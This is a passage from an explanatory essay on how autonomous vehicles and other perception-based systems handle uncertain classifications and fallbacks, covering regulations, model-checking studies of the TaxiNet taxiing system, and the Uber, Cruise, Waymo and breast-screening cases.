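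The reply fails when the states that perception leaves open require opposite actions. Near the end of a motorway slip road, a car's perception system may be unable to tell whether the lorry behind is making room. Joining is unsafe if the lorry isn't making room, and stopping there is unsafe either way. The planner is then in a stuck state, in which no available action is safe in every open state. Coarser categories don't help, because the planner needs the missing detail.

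A planner can avoid some stuck states by ignoring very unlikely possibilities. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) limits the probability that the car keeps a smaller safety margin than RSS would require if the car could see everything. In a simulated motorway merge, changing this limit traded safety against performance. PURSS allows the same trade through β. In the speed example, lowering β from 95% to 68% shortens the gap by about 4 metres, but raises the chance that the true speed is outside the interval, from 5% to 32%.

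Constant stopping is therefore not inevitable. It is most likely when perception abstains late, reports no bounds, or must meet an extremely high confidence level on fine details. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes that a system decide whether to act, sense again or abstain based on its uncertainty, the possible consequences and whether it could recover. By that standard, easing off 60 metres before the kerb is a good response to an abstention, while an emergency stop on a motorway is usually a last resort. Proposals and simulations cannot establish how often a real car would have to stop.

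### What the rules require of a fallback

Regulators write rules for the whole vehicle, so the rules cover what happens when the car can't continue rather than when a classifier may withhold a label. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane while a driver remains available. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

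Such a system issues a transition demand when it needs the driver to take over. UNECE explains in the introduction to the regulation that the car must then immediately suspend any on-board display the driver is using for other activities. The system keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, and slows the car to a stop at no more than about 4 m/s².

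At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while it brakes. Even at 50 km/h, it covers 139 metres before the driver takes over. A transition demand is therefore useless when the uncertainty is about a person at the kerb 60 metres ahead. It suits problems that can be predicted, such as faded lane markings or gathering fog, and perception has to keep working well enough for the car to drive safely until the driver takes over.

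SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the end point of a fallback a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 3, the system relies on a person who is ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system has to reach the minimal risk condition without one. J3016 doesn't limit how often a system may use its fallback.

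On 24 June 2026, countries adopted identical UN rules for fully automated driving under two international agreements, and officials expect them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Draft Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to that agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them do.

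Regulation No. 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case (a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe) and monitoring of cars in service than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026). The drafters also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one annex. Handover remains under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a car with one class of system should begin a user-requested handover only if it can judge that the user is available to drive.

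Regulation No. 157 sets no maximum number of transition demands per hour, and the session reports on Regulation No. 185 mention no limit on fallbacks or abstentions. The safety case can limit them indirectly, because the manufacturer has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A total-risk sum would show whether frequent abstention undermines that claim, but it needs data on how fallbacks turn out, and the draft's reporting requirements may not supply all of it. SAE, which publishes J3016, pointed out in an April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when the car reaches one by stopping in an unsafe place. A car that abstained every evening and stopped in a live lane would therefore generate no reports under that item.

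## Model checking and simulation of systems that abstain

Before a vehicle goes into service, engineers have few records of how its fallbacks turn out. They can still estimate the total risk by modelling the whole system, including what it does after an abstention, and calculating how often the model reaches an unsafe state.

The camera and the network that reads its images are harder to model than the controller and the vehicle. Engineers wrote the control program and know how the vehicle moves, but nobody can list every image a camera might produce, and the network may have millions of parameters. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway.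 TaxiNet estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is heading.

### Replacing the camera with a table

1. The engineers divide the aircraft's position into five bands, from far left to far right, and its heading into left, straight and right. The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.
2. They run the network on labelled images and count how often it reports each band when the aircraft is really in a given band.
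3. They divide the counts by the number of images in each true band to get probabilities.
4. They join this table to a model of the controller, which chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right, and a model of how the aircraft moves. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.
5. A probabilistic model checker calculates the probability that the chain reaches a failure within a given number of steps.

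The table for heading, from 11,108 images, looks like this.

| True heading | Network reports left | Reports straight | Reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

An aircraft that is heading straight appears to be heading left 30.4% of the time. If it also appears to be on the centre line, the controller turns it to the right, although it needed no correction.

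The size of the table depends on the number of bands, not on the size of the network, so the calculation is fast. PRISM, the model checker that Păsăreanu and colleagues used, finished its longest runs in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

### A guard for a taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues also gave TaxiNet a reject option, which they call a run-time guard. Using 5,554 other images, they looked for patterns in the network's internal values that occurred only when its estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern matched 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. The guard rejects any image that matches one of the more common patterns. The system then takes another reading, and aborts after ten rejections in a row.

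The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, a coverage of 82.1%. The next table compares the network's accuracy on all the images with its accuracy on the accepted ones.

| True state | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| **Position, overall** | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Far left | 25.4% | 30.3% |
| Left | 36.8% | 43.9% |
| Centre | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Right | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| Far right | 35.6% | 42.2% |
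| **Heading, overall** | 69.99% | 76.0% |
| Left | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Straight | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| Right | 51.6% | 63.2% |

Accuracy improved overall but fell by three percentage points for aircraft to the right of the line. Even on accepted images, the network got about a third of positions wrong.

In the model, the guard lowered the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far. The published probabilities are enough to work out a short run by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. The guard reduces the probability of leaving in three moves from 0.91% to 0.40%, and the probability of turning too far in the same three moves from 1.7% to 0.8%.

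Over 99% of the risk of leaving the taxiway in three moves is on the right-hand side, where the aircraft has to make three mistakes in a row.

| Mistake | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Turns right when it should go straight | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| Goes straight when it should turn back | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| Goes straight again at the far right | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| All three | 0.91% | 0.39% |

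The modelled risk can fall much more than the classifier's error rate because it is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of three mistakes. Here, each mistake becomes only somewhat less likely, but the risk falls by more than half.

The second row also shows why the lower accuracy to the right of the line did not cancel the benefit. The change in position estimates alone would have raised that probability from 19.9% to 20.7%, but the better heading estimates brought it down to 14.9%. With a different controller, the loss of accuracy in one band might have outweighed the gain in the others, so an engineer has to check a reject rule together with the controller that will use it.

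The table's entries are estimates from a finite number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool to turn this uncertainty into confidence intervals for the risk of failure, but it could handle only four steps within their two-hour limit. In their code, four steps allow three moves, the minimum for leaving the taxiway. Even for four steps, they had to treat errors that never occurred in the data as impossible. For example, the network classified none of the 629 images taken at the far right as "left", which at 95% confidence rules out only error rates above about 0.5%. In the one case they could check, leaving out such errors made very little difference.

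### When repeated readings fail together

The guard rejects 17.9% of images, and in the model each reading has that chance of rejection regardless of the previous result. The probability of three rejections in a row is then 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But glare or a wet lens that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. If each rejection makes the next one 90% likely, the probability rises to 0.179 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 14.5%.

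The difference is far larger for the ten rejections that make the system abort. Their probability is about 3 in 100 million under independence but 6.9% with 90% persistence. The very small probability of aborting, which Păsăreanu and colleagues take as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well, follows largely from the independence assumption.

The model also keeps the aircraft in place during repeated readings until the guard accepts an image, whereas a real aircraft would keep rolling unless it braked. It uses the same rejection rate in every state, although the guard rejects 5% of the images in which the aircraft is heading left and 21% of those in which it is heading straight. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a more precise model could use a separate rate for each state.

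Wrong labels can persist, just as rejections can. The three mistakes on the right-hand side have a joint probability of 0.91% because the model draws each one independently. If each mistake instead made the next one 50% likely, the joint probability would be 0.266 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.6%.

An engineer can add this kind of memory to the model by including the outcome of the last reading in its state. Measuring how often one rejection follows another is harder, because it requires recordings in their original order. A collection of separate images gives only the overall rejection rate. Dependence between frames reduces the effective sample size of a statistical certificate, and in this model it also changes the predicted behaviour.

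Lighting is one condition that persists. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then modelled an aircraft over two stretches of 20 steps each, with at least a 90% probability that it started on the line and heading straight. The table gives the highest probability of failure consistent with that starting condition.

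| Light in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Redrawn at every step from the pooled images | 30.7% |

A model built from the pooled images gives a risk of 30.7%, which is ten times the risk on a bright day and a little over half the risk in the dark.

This study did not include a reject option, but a guard would need separate rejection rates for the same reason. If it rejected 5% of bright images and 50% of dark ones, the probability of three rejections in a row would be about 0.01% in bright light and 12.5% in the dark, even if readings were independent within each condition.

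### Shields and stuck states

The TaxiNet guard either accepts a single estimate or discards it. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) instead kept every state that was plausible given the image. They used a shield, which removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses one.

For each true state and action, a model checker calculates the probability of failing in the following steps, assuming later choices minimize it. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most a limit λ. The network then outputs a prediction set of states instead of a single estimate, and the shield allows only the actions that it would allow in every state in the set. PURSS uses the same rule but takes the safe actions for each state from driving rules.

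The rule can leave the system in a stuck state. Suppose an aircraft in the TaxiNet model is at the far left of the taxiway, and perception can't determine whether it is heading left or right. If it is heading left, it has to turn right to stay on the taxiway, but if it is already heading right, the same turn takes it past the 35-degree limit, so no action is safe in both cases.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a small wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft on a simulated taxiway. They collected 5,500 images and used 60% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. The prediction sets had guarantees of 95%, 99% or 99.5%, and λ was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A model checker then calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing for runs of up to 30 steps. For comparison, they modelled a system that used the network's single best estimate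 and a shield built for perfect perception. That system could not get stuck because its shield always allowed at least one action.

Stronger guarantees made the system less likely to fail but more likely to get stuck, because larger sets leave fewer actions that are safe in every state. With a 95% guarantee, the system rarely got stuck and was more likely to finish its run than the comparison system. At 99% and 99.5%, it was very likely to get stuck and less likely to finish.

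Getting stuck can lower a system's probability of failure without making the remaining steps any safer, because a stuck run ends and can no longer fail. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of failing at each step and never gets stuck. Over 30 steps, it fails in 26% of runs. If it also has a 10% chance of getting stuck at each step, it fails in only 8.8% of runs, but it gets stuck in 88% and finishes only 3%.

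Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens after the system gets stuck. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that it could take another reading, stop or alert an operator, but they do not model these fallbacks. In the example, the total risk would fall only if the fallback led to harm in fewer than about one in five stuck runs. An aircraft on an empty taxiway can probably stop safely, but a car on a motorway slip road may not be able to.

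### Why the safety theorem stops at perfect perception

Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of failure for a shielded system with perfect perception. If the system starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability that it fails within n steps is at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^n.$$

With λ = 0.1 and n = 30, this limit is 96%, so the theorem guarantees very little. The limit grows with each step because the shield only checks that a safe enough continuation exists. The controller need not follow that continuation, and at the next step it may choose another action that uses the full 10% allowance. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 5% over 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.0017, and a value that small would leave the system stuck more often. The actual risk can be far below the theorem's limit, particularly if the controller always picks the safest allowed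 action.

The proof assumes that the shield has access to the true state. A prediction set may omit that state, and the shield may then allow an action that is unsafe in it. If sets omitted the true state independently at 5% of steps, the probability of at least one omission in a 30-step run would be 79%. At 0.5% of steps, it would be 14%. Many of these omissions would be harmless, because the allowed action might still be safe, but the theorem does not show how many. Scarbro and colleagues leave a proof for imperfect perception to future work.

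Even the guarantee for a single step holds only if the calibration images come from the same distribution as the images the system sees in use. But the shield changes the system's actions, which changes where it goes and what it sees. In the paper's theory, the calibration data come from an unshielded system that acts at random. In the experiment, the researchers collected the data by placing the robot at random positions on the taxiway.

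Suppose the sets contain the true state 99% of the time near the centre line and 75% of the time near the edge. If one-sixth of the calibration images come from near the edge, coverage averages 95%. If the shielded system spends half its time near the edge, the average falls to 87%. The average could instead rise if the shield kept the system closer to the centre line.

Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new calibration data with the shielded system, recalculating the sets and repeating the process. But each new calibration changes the sets, which again changes the system's actions. The researchers have not yet tested whether the procedure restores the guarantee.

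The model checker's estimate of how the strictest shield fails also depends on the network's output for very few images. The test set contains 825 images, so prediction sets that miss the true state 0.5% of the time would miss it in only about four.

### Planning for a failed check

A planner can use a rejected label if it knows that the label failed a check. DeepDECS, a method by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, gives the controller the outcome of checks on each prediction, so the controller can respond differently to the same label depending on whether it passed. Scarbro and colleagues describe the method as automatic controller construction that incorporates verification of the network and measures of its uncertainty. Păsăreanu and colleagues, whose guard study builds on DeepDECS, note that DeepDECS does not calculate confidence intervals.

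The TaxiNet counts show how much information a controller can get from a failed check. Subtracting the accepted images from the full set leaves the rejected ones. The next table covers only the images for which the network reported "heading left".

| True heading | 3,366 accepted images | 994 rejected images |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 56.5% | 10.9% |
| Straight | 41.2% | 75.6% |
| Right | 2.3% | 13.6% |

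If the report passes the check, the aircraft is probably heading left. If it fails, the aircraft is probably heading straight, and turning right to correct the supposed error would usually be a mistake. A system that discards every rejected label loses this information. These probabilities depend on the mix of headings in the dataset, in which 63% of the images show an aircraft heading straight.

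A check may also fail too late for any response to be safe. Sinha and colleagues proposed fallback-safe model predictive control in 2023 to address this. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The fallback-safe version also keeps a recovery path available at every step, even before the monitor reports a problem.

For example, a car that needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h could always keep 31 metres of road ahead that it has already found to be clear. If the classifier then abstained, the car could stop without needing another label. A shielded system could similarly avoid states from which a single uninformative image could leave it with no permitted action. The car would drive more slowly, since it would have to give up some actions that would have been safe if perception had kept working. The stretch it has checked can also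 become unsafe, for instance if someone then steps into the road.

Engineers can also start from the vehicle and work out what it needs from perception. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues remove the network from the model and calculate which sequences of estimates would keep the rest of the system safe. This gives the weakest possible requirement, which excludes only sequences that could lead to failure. Engineers can use it as a specification for training and testing, or in a monitor that raises an alarm when the network's output violates it.

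A monitor on a real aircraft can't compare each estimate with the true position, because the aircraft uses the network to find that position. The method therefore also produces a stricter requirement that refers only to the estimates. The monitor checks this requirement by using the model to predict where each command could take the aircraft. This guarantee does not need a table of error probabilities, but it fails if the aircraft skids in a way the model leaves out. It also does not specify what the aircraft should do after an alarm.

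### Allowing for errors in the table

If the table, the controller and the vehicle model are right, the system fails as often as the model checker calculates, but the calculation can't show that the table is right.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each probability in the table with a range. They study a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, using a detection network whose reliability depends on the obstacle's distance. They divide the distance into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin, then widen the interval because the rate may vary within the bin.

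Suppose the network detects the obstacle in 90 of 100 independent images taken between 40 and 45 metres away. The 95% confidence interval for the detection probability is about 82% to 95%. If a curve fitted to all the data changes by 4 percentage points across this 5-metre bin, the interval is widened by 4 points at each end, to 78% to 99%. The model checker then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of a safe stop that are consistent with the ranges for all the bins.

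Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built the table from 181,000 detections, recorded in 500 approaches at 6 m/s. Then they ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s, and the car crashed 330 times. The new method's range contained the measured safety rate for every bin width they tried, whereas a model that used single probabilities never did. Confidence intervals without the extra widening contained it only when the bins were small.

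The method's proof assumes that the fitted curve captures at least as much variation as exists within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues found that this assumption largely held in their experiments and left its theoretical study to future work. The confidence intervals also treat the detections as independent, even though each approach supplied about 360 detections, so the intervals may be too narrow. The ranges were already broad for large bins, and a range that is too broad can't help anyone decide whether the car is safe enough.

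This study did not include abstention either. But the method allows any finite list of outputs, so engineers could add "abstain" as a third output with its own range in each bin.

A range that allows for finite data does not protect against a change in conditions. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images represent the conditions the aircraft will meet and that these will not change. An earlier study of simulated lane-keeping and crop-scouting vehicles, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), compared a real network with a simplified model that was provably safe. The two matched more than 90% of the time in some conditions but poorly in others. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that only measurements can establish how close such a model is to the real perception system, because nobody fully knows how light, road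 surface and other conditions affect the real system's output.

A simulator can supply these measurements only for the conditions programmed into it. To check a table outdoors, engineers need labelled recordings from the vehicle itself, made while it responds to its own abstentions. They can then compare the error rates, rejection rates and lengths of runs of rejections in the recordings with those in the model.

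## Abstention in cars and clinics

Companies rarely release recordings of that kind, so most of what the public knows about how vehicles handle uncertainty comes from investigations after something went wrong. Two of the best-documented cases are Uber's in 2018, in which a planner had to handle a label that kept changing, and Cruise's in 2023, in which a fallback injured someone. Neither involves abstention in the strict sense. Waymo's robotaxis do abstain, sometimes asking a person before crossing at a dark traffic light, and so does breast-screening software that leaves some scans unmarked.

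### Uber: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber gave its data to the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline of the last seconds before the impact.

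The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the object's path from the typical goal for that label, such as following the lane, and from the object's earlier tracked positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using those earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it assumed the object would stay where it was and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

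| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
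| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The woman was walking across the road, but the software never predicted that path. Each time it gave her a new label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. Away from crosswalks, the software could predict a crossing only from the speed of someone it had continuously labelled a pedestrian, so even the label "pedestrian" would have helped only if it had lasted.

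"Other" resembles an abstention, since the software used it for objects it could not identify. But the planner treated it as a claim that the object was stationary. Keeping every label open, as PURSS does, would not have solved the problem if each label had kept its own predicted path, because none of the paths for "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other" crossed the road. The planner needed the pedestrian's earlier positions, or at least a limit on how far an unknown object could move.

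The vehicle had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 72 km/h, 74 metres from the point of collision. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the vehicle needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have avoided the collision by starting to brake about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that point, however, the software still predicted that the object would stay out of the vehicle's lane.

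Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to hold off braking for one second. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but she received no alert. By the end of the delay, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

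The vehicle had about 22 metres left when it detected the emergency. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Immediate braking at that rate would have stopped it in about 21 metres. With any lag in the brakes, it would probably still have collided, but at a much lower speed than the actual 63 km/h.

Uber relied on the operator as the fallback. She looked down towards her phone about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but the NTSB described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. In autumn 2017, Uber had gone from two operators in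 each vehicle to one.

Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the vehicle. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its own system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

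After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, the new software braked in time, but it labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact. The simulation therefore does not show that keeping her earlier positions would have been enough while the label was still changing.

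### Cruise: a fallback that depended on perception

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 30 km/h, and stopped less than two seconds later. It then started moving again and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching 12 km/h.

The second movement was a fallback. After a collision, the software either kept the car in place or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified this impact as a side collision and pulled the car over. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, traced the mistake in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission,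 which regulates robotaxi services.

Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that tracked objects for collision detection detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A second error then made the car move even though it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. The software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the location as a place to stop.

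The software had also classified the woman only intermittently, but Exponent found that this did not contribute to the second movement. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles like a pedestrian. A coarse category like this can protect a planner from an uncertain label, and here it worked as intended. The design failed because the fallback also depended on the location of the impact, which the software had got wrong.

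If the software had left the location of the impact undecided, it could have chosen the action acceptable in both cases. Staying put might have blocked a lane after a side collision, but pulling over after a frontal collision could drag someone under the car. The rule PURSS uses would therefore favour staying put, unless remaining in the lane was itself dangerous.

A camera on the left side of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the second movement. The software briefly detected them but did not track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which triggered a response to a suspected malfunction. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

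A car still has to reach its minimal risk condition safely. In this case, the car had to move to reach its intended stopping place, and moving was safe only if nobody was under it. A specification that sends the car to the roadside whenever perception is in doubt can thus depend on perception when it is least reliable. The total-risk sum needs to include a separate measured rate of harm for the fallback.

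That rate can be too low to measure on the road before an accident happens. After reviewing its driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that the same fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven a little over 5 million miles in total. At the estimated rate, the expected number of such collisions over that distance is between 0.05 and 0.5, so a company with the same fault would most likely have had none.

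Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary.

### Waymo: many requests at once

Waymo's cars abstain in nearly the sense defined for classifiers. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed. The car waits for the answer. This is a sensible fallback for one uncertain car at one junction if someone answers quickly.

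On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California regulator, the first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and tried to park its cars or return them to their depots. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Together,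 these stops lasted at least 53 hours.

Waymo attributes some of them to congestion, other drivers' behaviour and routine traffic conditions, so not all were abstentions at dark lights. The car eventually continued by itself in more than 96% of cases, and staff retrieved the rest. Waymo knew of two vehicles that emergency workers had to move.

Such a fallback can fail suddenly as cars need help more often. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so the workers can handle 40 requests a minute. If each car needs help once in every hour of driving, about 13 requests arrive each minute and few cars have to queue. If each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the workers cannot keep up. The queue grows until about 400 cars are stopped and the 400 still moving send only 40 requests a minute, which the workers can handle. Each stopped car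 waits about ten minutes.

In this example, the cars need help six times as often, but the wait for an answer rises from about half a minute to ten minutes. This can happen even if the classifier is as accurate as before. A monthly average abstention rate would hide the problem, because the wait depends on how many cars abstain within the same few minutes.

In the taxiing model, glare could make one vehicle's successive readings fail together. A power cut can make readings fail together across a fleet, and it can also disrupt the fallback of asking a remote worker. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the San Francisco outage affected cellular networks as well as traffic signals. A car that has lost its connection cannot get an answer even if a remote worker is free.

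Stopped cars can also obstruct one another. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as a separate case. Answering requests in the order they arrive could then give a car permission to proceed while another still blocks its way.

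This complicates Chow's rule, which assumes a fixed penalty for abstaining. A car that abstains at a junction may wait only a few seconds if the remote workers are idle, but it may wait ten minutes and delay an ambulance if hundreds of cars are waiting. The best threshold therefore depends on how many other cars are abstaining, which is information an individual car lacks unless the company sends it.

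Waymo's changes address part of this. It now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a region as having a power cut so that cars there have more context and ask for help less often. In the example with 20 workers, halving the requests per car would remove most of the queue. Knowing that the whole district has lost power is a good reason to ask less often, because it makes a dark signal easier to interpret. A shortage of workers is a weaker reason, because it doesn't make the junction safer to cross. If the cars still need help, the company has to limit the number on the road or get them out of traffic before the queue forms.

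Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). The California regulator asked Waymo about the stoppages as part of a wider review of its robotaxi rules. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the review to address. A useful rule could require a company to show how its fallback performs when a large share of its fleet requests assistance at once, including when the mobile network is down.

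### Breast screening: when a second reader has time

In 2022, Leibig and colleagues tested a reject option, which they called decision referral, on X-rays from breast cancer screening. The software assessed only the scans for which its confidence was high and referred the others to a radiologist. When it assessed every scan, it was less accurate than the average radiologist, but the software and radiologist together were more accurate than the radiologist alone. The researchers simulated this on past scans, so it did not affect anyone's care.

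PRAIM, a study published in 2025, followed the use of similar software in Germany's screening programme. The software marked scans as normal if it was confident they showed no cancer. If it rated a scan highly suspicious and the radiologist had judged it normal, it prompted the radiologist to look again. It left the remaining scans unmarked, and radiologists read these as they would without it. Two radiologists still read each woman's scans, so a "normal" mark did not replace human review.

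Radiologists using the software found more cancers without recalling more women. This is encouraging for the arrangement as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of abstention, because the alerts and the "normal" marks could also have changed the results. Radiologists chose whether to use the software, so the study was not randomised, and differences between the groups could explain some of the improvement even after statistical adjustment.

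MASAI, a randomised trial of cancer screening in Sweden, published its final results in 2026. Its software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds was no worse than with standard double reading, within a margin the researchers had set in advance. The result supports using software to direct human attention, but it does not test a reject option because the software did not abstain.

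The radiologist in PRAIM is a much stronger fallback than a remote worker answering a robotaxi. The radiologist sees the same images as the software, is trained to interpret them without it, and can compare them with earlier scans or consult a colleague. The patient has usually gone home, and the answer isn't needed within minutes. A driver who has just looked up from a phone has to understand the scene and act within a second or two.

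Clinics can still run out of human attention. Suppose a screening centre handles 1,000 scans a day, and a new X-ray machine produces images unlike those the software was trained on, so unmarked scans rise from 400 to 600. If each of the extra 200 scans takes one more minute to read, the radiologists have more than three hours of extra work, and some women may get their results a day later. The delay matters, but a waiting scan does not block the next one, and the centre can bring in another reader the following morning.

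A "normal" mark can also make a radiologist look less carefully, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road, which weakens the fallback. A second reader offers less protection if both readers have seen the mark. An evaluation of the reject option should therefore report how many cancers were in scans marked normal and how many of those the radiologists still found. Neither number can be determined from a higher overall detection rate.

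### What companies disclose

Waymo has published the number of crossings and long stops its cars made, but not how often they asked for help, so their abstention rate cannot be calculated. Their coverage would be 90% if they asked at 700 of 7,000 dark signals, but 50% if they asked at 3,500. Waymo also has not published how often cars that did not ask made a mistake. The count of long stops excludes waits under two minutes, so a car that waited 110 seconds at every junction would not add to it.

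Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to give the regulator even the number of long stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the figure three weeks later but maintained that similar data in its quarterly reports should remain confidential.

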